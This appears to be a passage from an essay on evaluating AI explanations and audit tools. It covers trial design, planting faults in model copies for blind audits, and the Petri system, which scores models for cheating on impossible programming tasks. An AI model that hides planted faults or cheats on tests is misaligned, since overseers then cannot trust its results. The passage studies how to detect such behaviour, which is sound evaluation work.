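Participants in many trials are new to the task, spend only a few minutes on it, and face no bad consequences if they are wrong. Those in the film-review study took 13 minutes on average. A loan officer who sees the same kind of explanation every day might learn when it is reliable, but this requires feedback, which trials don't always give. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, lists ten studies that gave feedback during the main task, nearly all involving classification or prediction. Some laboratory tasks also leave little room for improvement,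 since most people can tell whether a review is positive without help.

Tests with AI auditors may also understate the benefits. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, such as when keeping track of a long investigation. More capable agents may make better use of the tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 neglected.

Laboratory tasks can also overstate the benefits. Participants know they should read the explanation, while a busy loan officer may ignore it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours also succeed on natural ones.

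The objection is a good reason to run trials with real users and real cases, but not to assume a benefit without trial evidence, especially when the explanation takes time to read and can increase reliance on wrong predictions.

### What a team can test before deployment

The easiest test is to give a few intended users past cases with known answers and show them only the input and the prediction, without an explanation. If they already do about as well as anyone could, an explanation can improve little. If they do badly, the team can learn from their mistakes what an explanation needs to address.

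The team should next compare three groups: one that sees only the prediction, one that also sees the real explanation, and one that sees a placebo instead of the real explanation, such as the explanation for a different applicant. Showing people similar past cases instead of an explanation is another useful comparison. The test cases should include enough wrong predictions to measure separately how much people rely on those. The team should choose the main outcome in advance and record how long people take.

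Such a trial can detect only large effects. If 20 people in each group judge 20 cases and about half of their answers are right, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true margin is wider, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The trial could probably detect a gain of 15 points, but not the 3 points that separated LIME from random highlighting. A team that sees no difference should therefore report the confidence interval instead of concluding that the explanation has no effect.

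To test fault-finding, the team can plant a fault in a copy of the model and ask reviewers to examine both versions without knowing which is which. Any fault they report in the original counts as a false alarm. Reviewers must not be able to detect the planted fault from unintended clues. When Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models, they made sure that flawed and clean models answered every query in the same form, and they checked whether the AI auditor had tried to look inside the tool.

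AI reviewers make it practical to repeat the test many times, but small changes in their instructions can alter the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used a system called Petri to look for cheating on impossible programming tasks. In Petri, one language model invents situations to test another, and further models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's past behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing of models. A short description of the benchmark behind those records, without the records, produced most of the increase. A team that gives an AI reviewer a new explanation tool should therefore also test the reviewer with only the tool's description.
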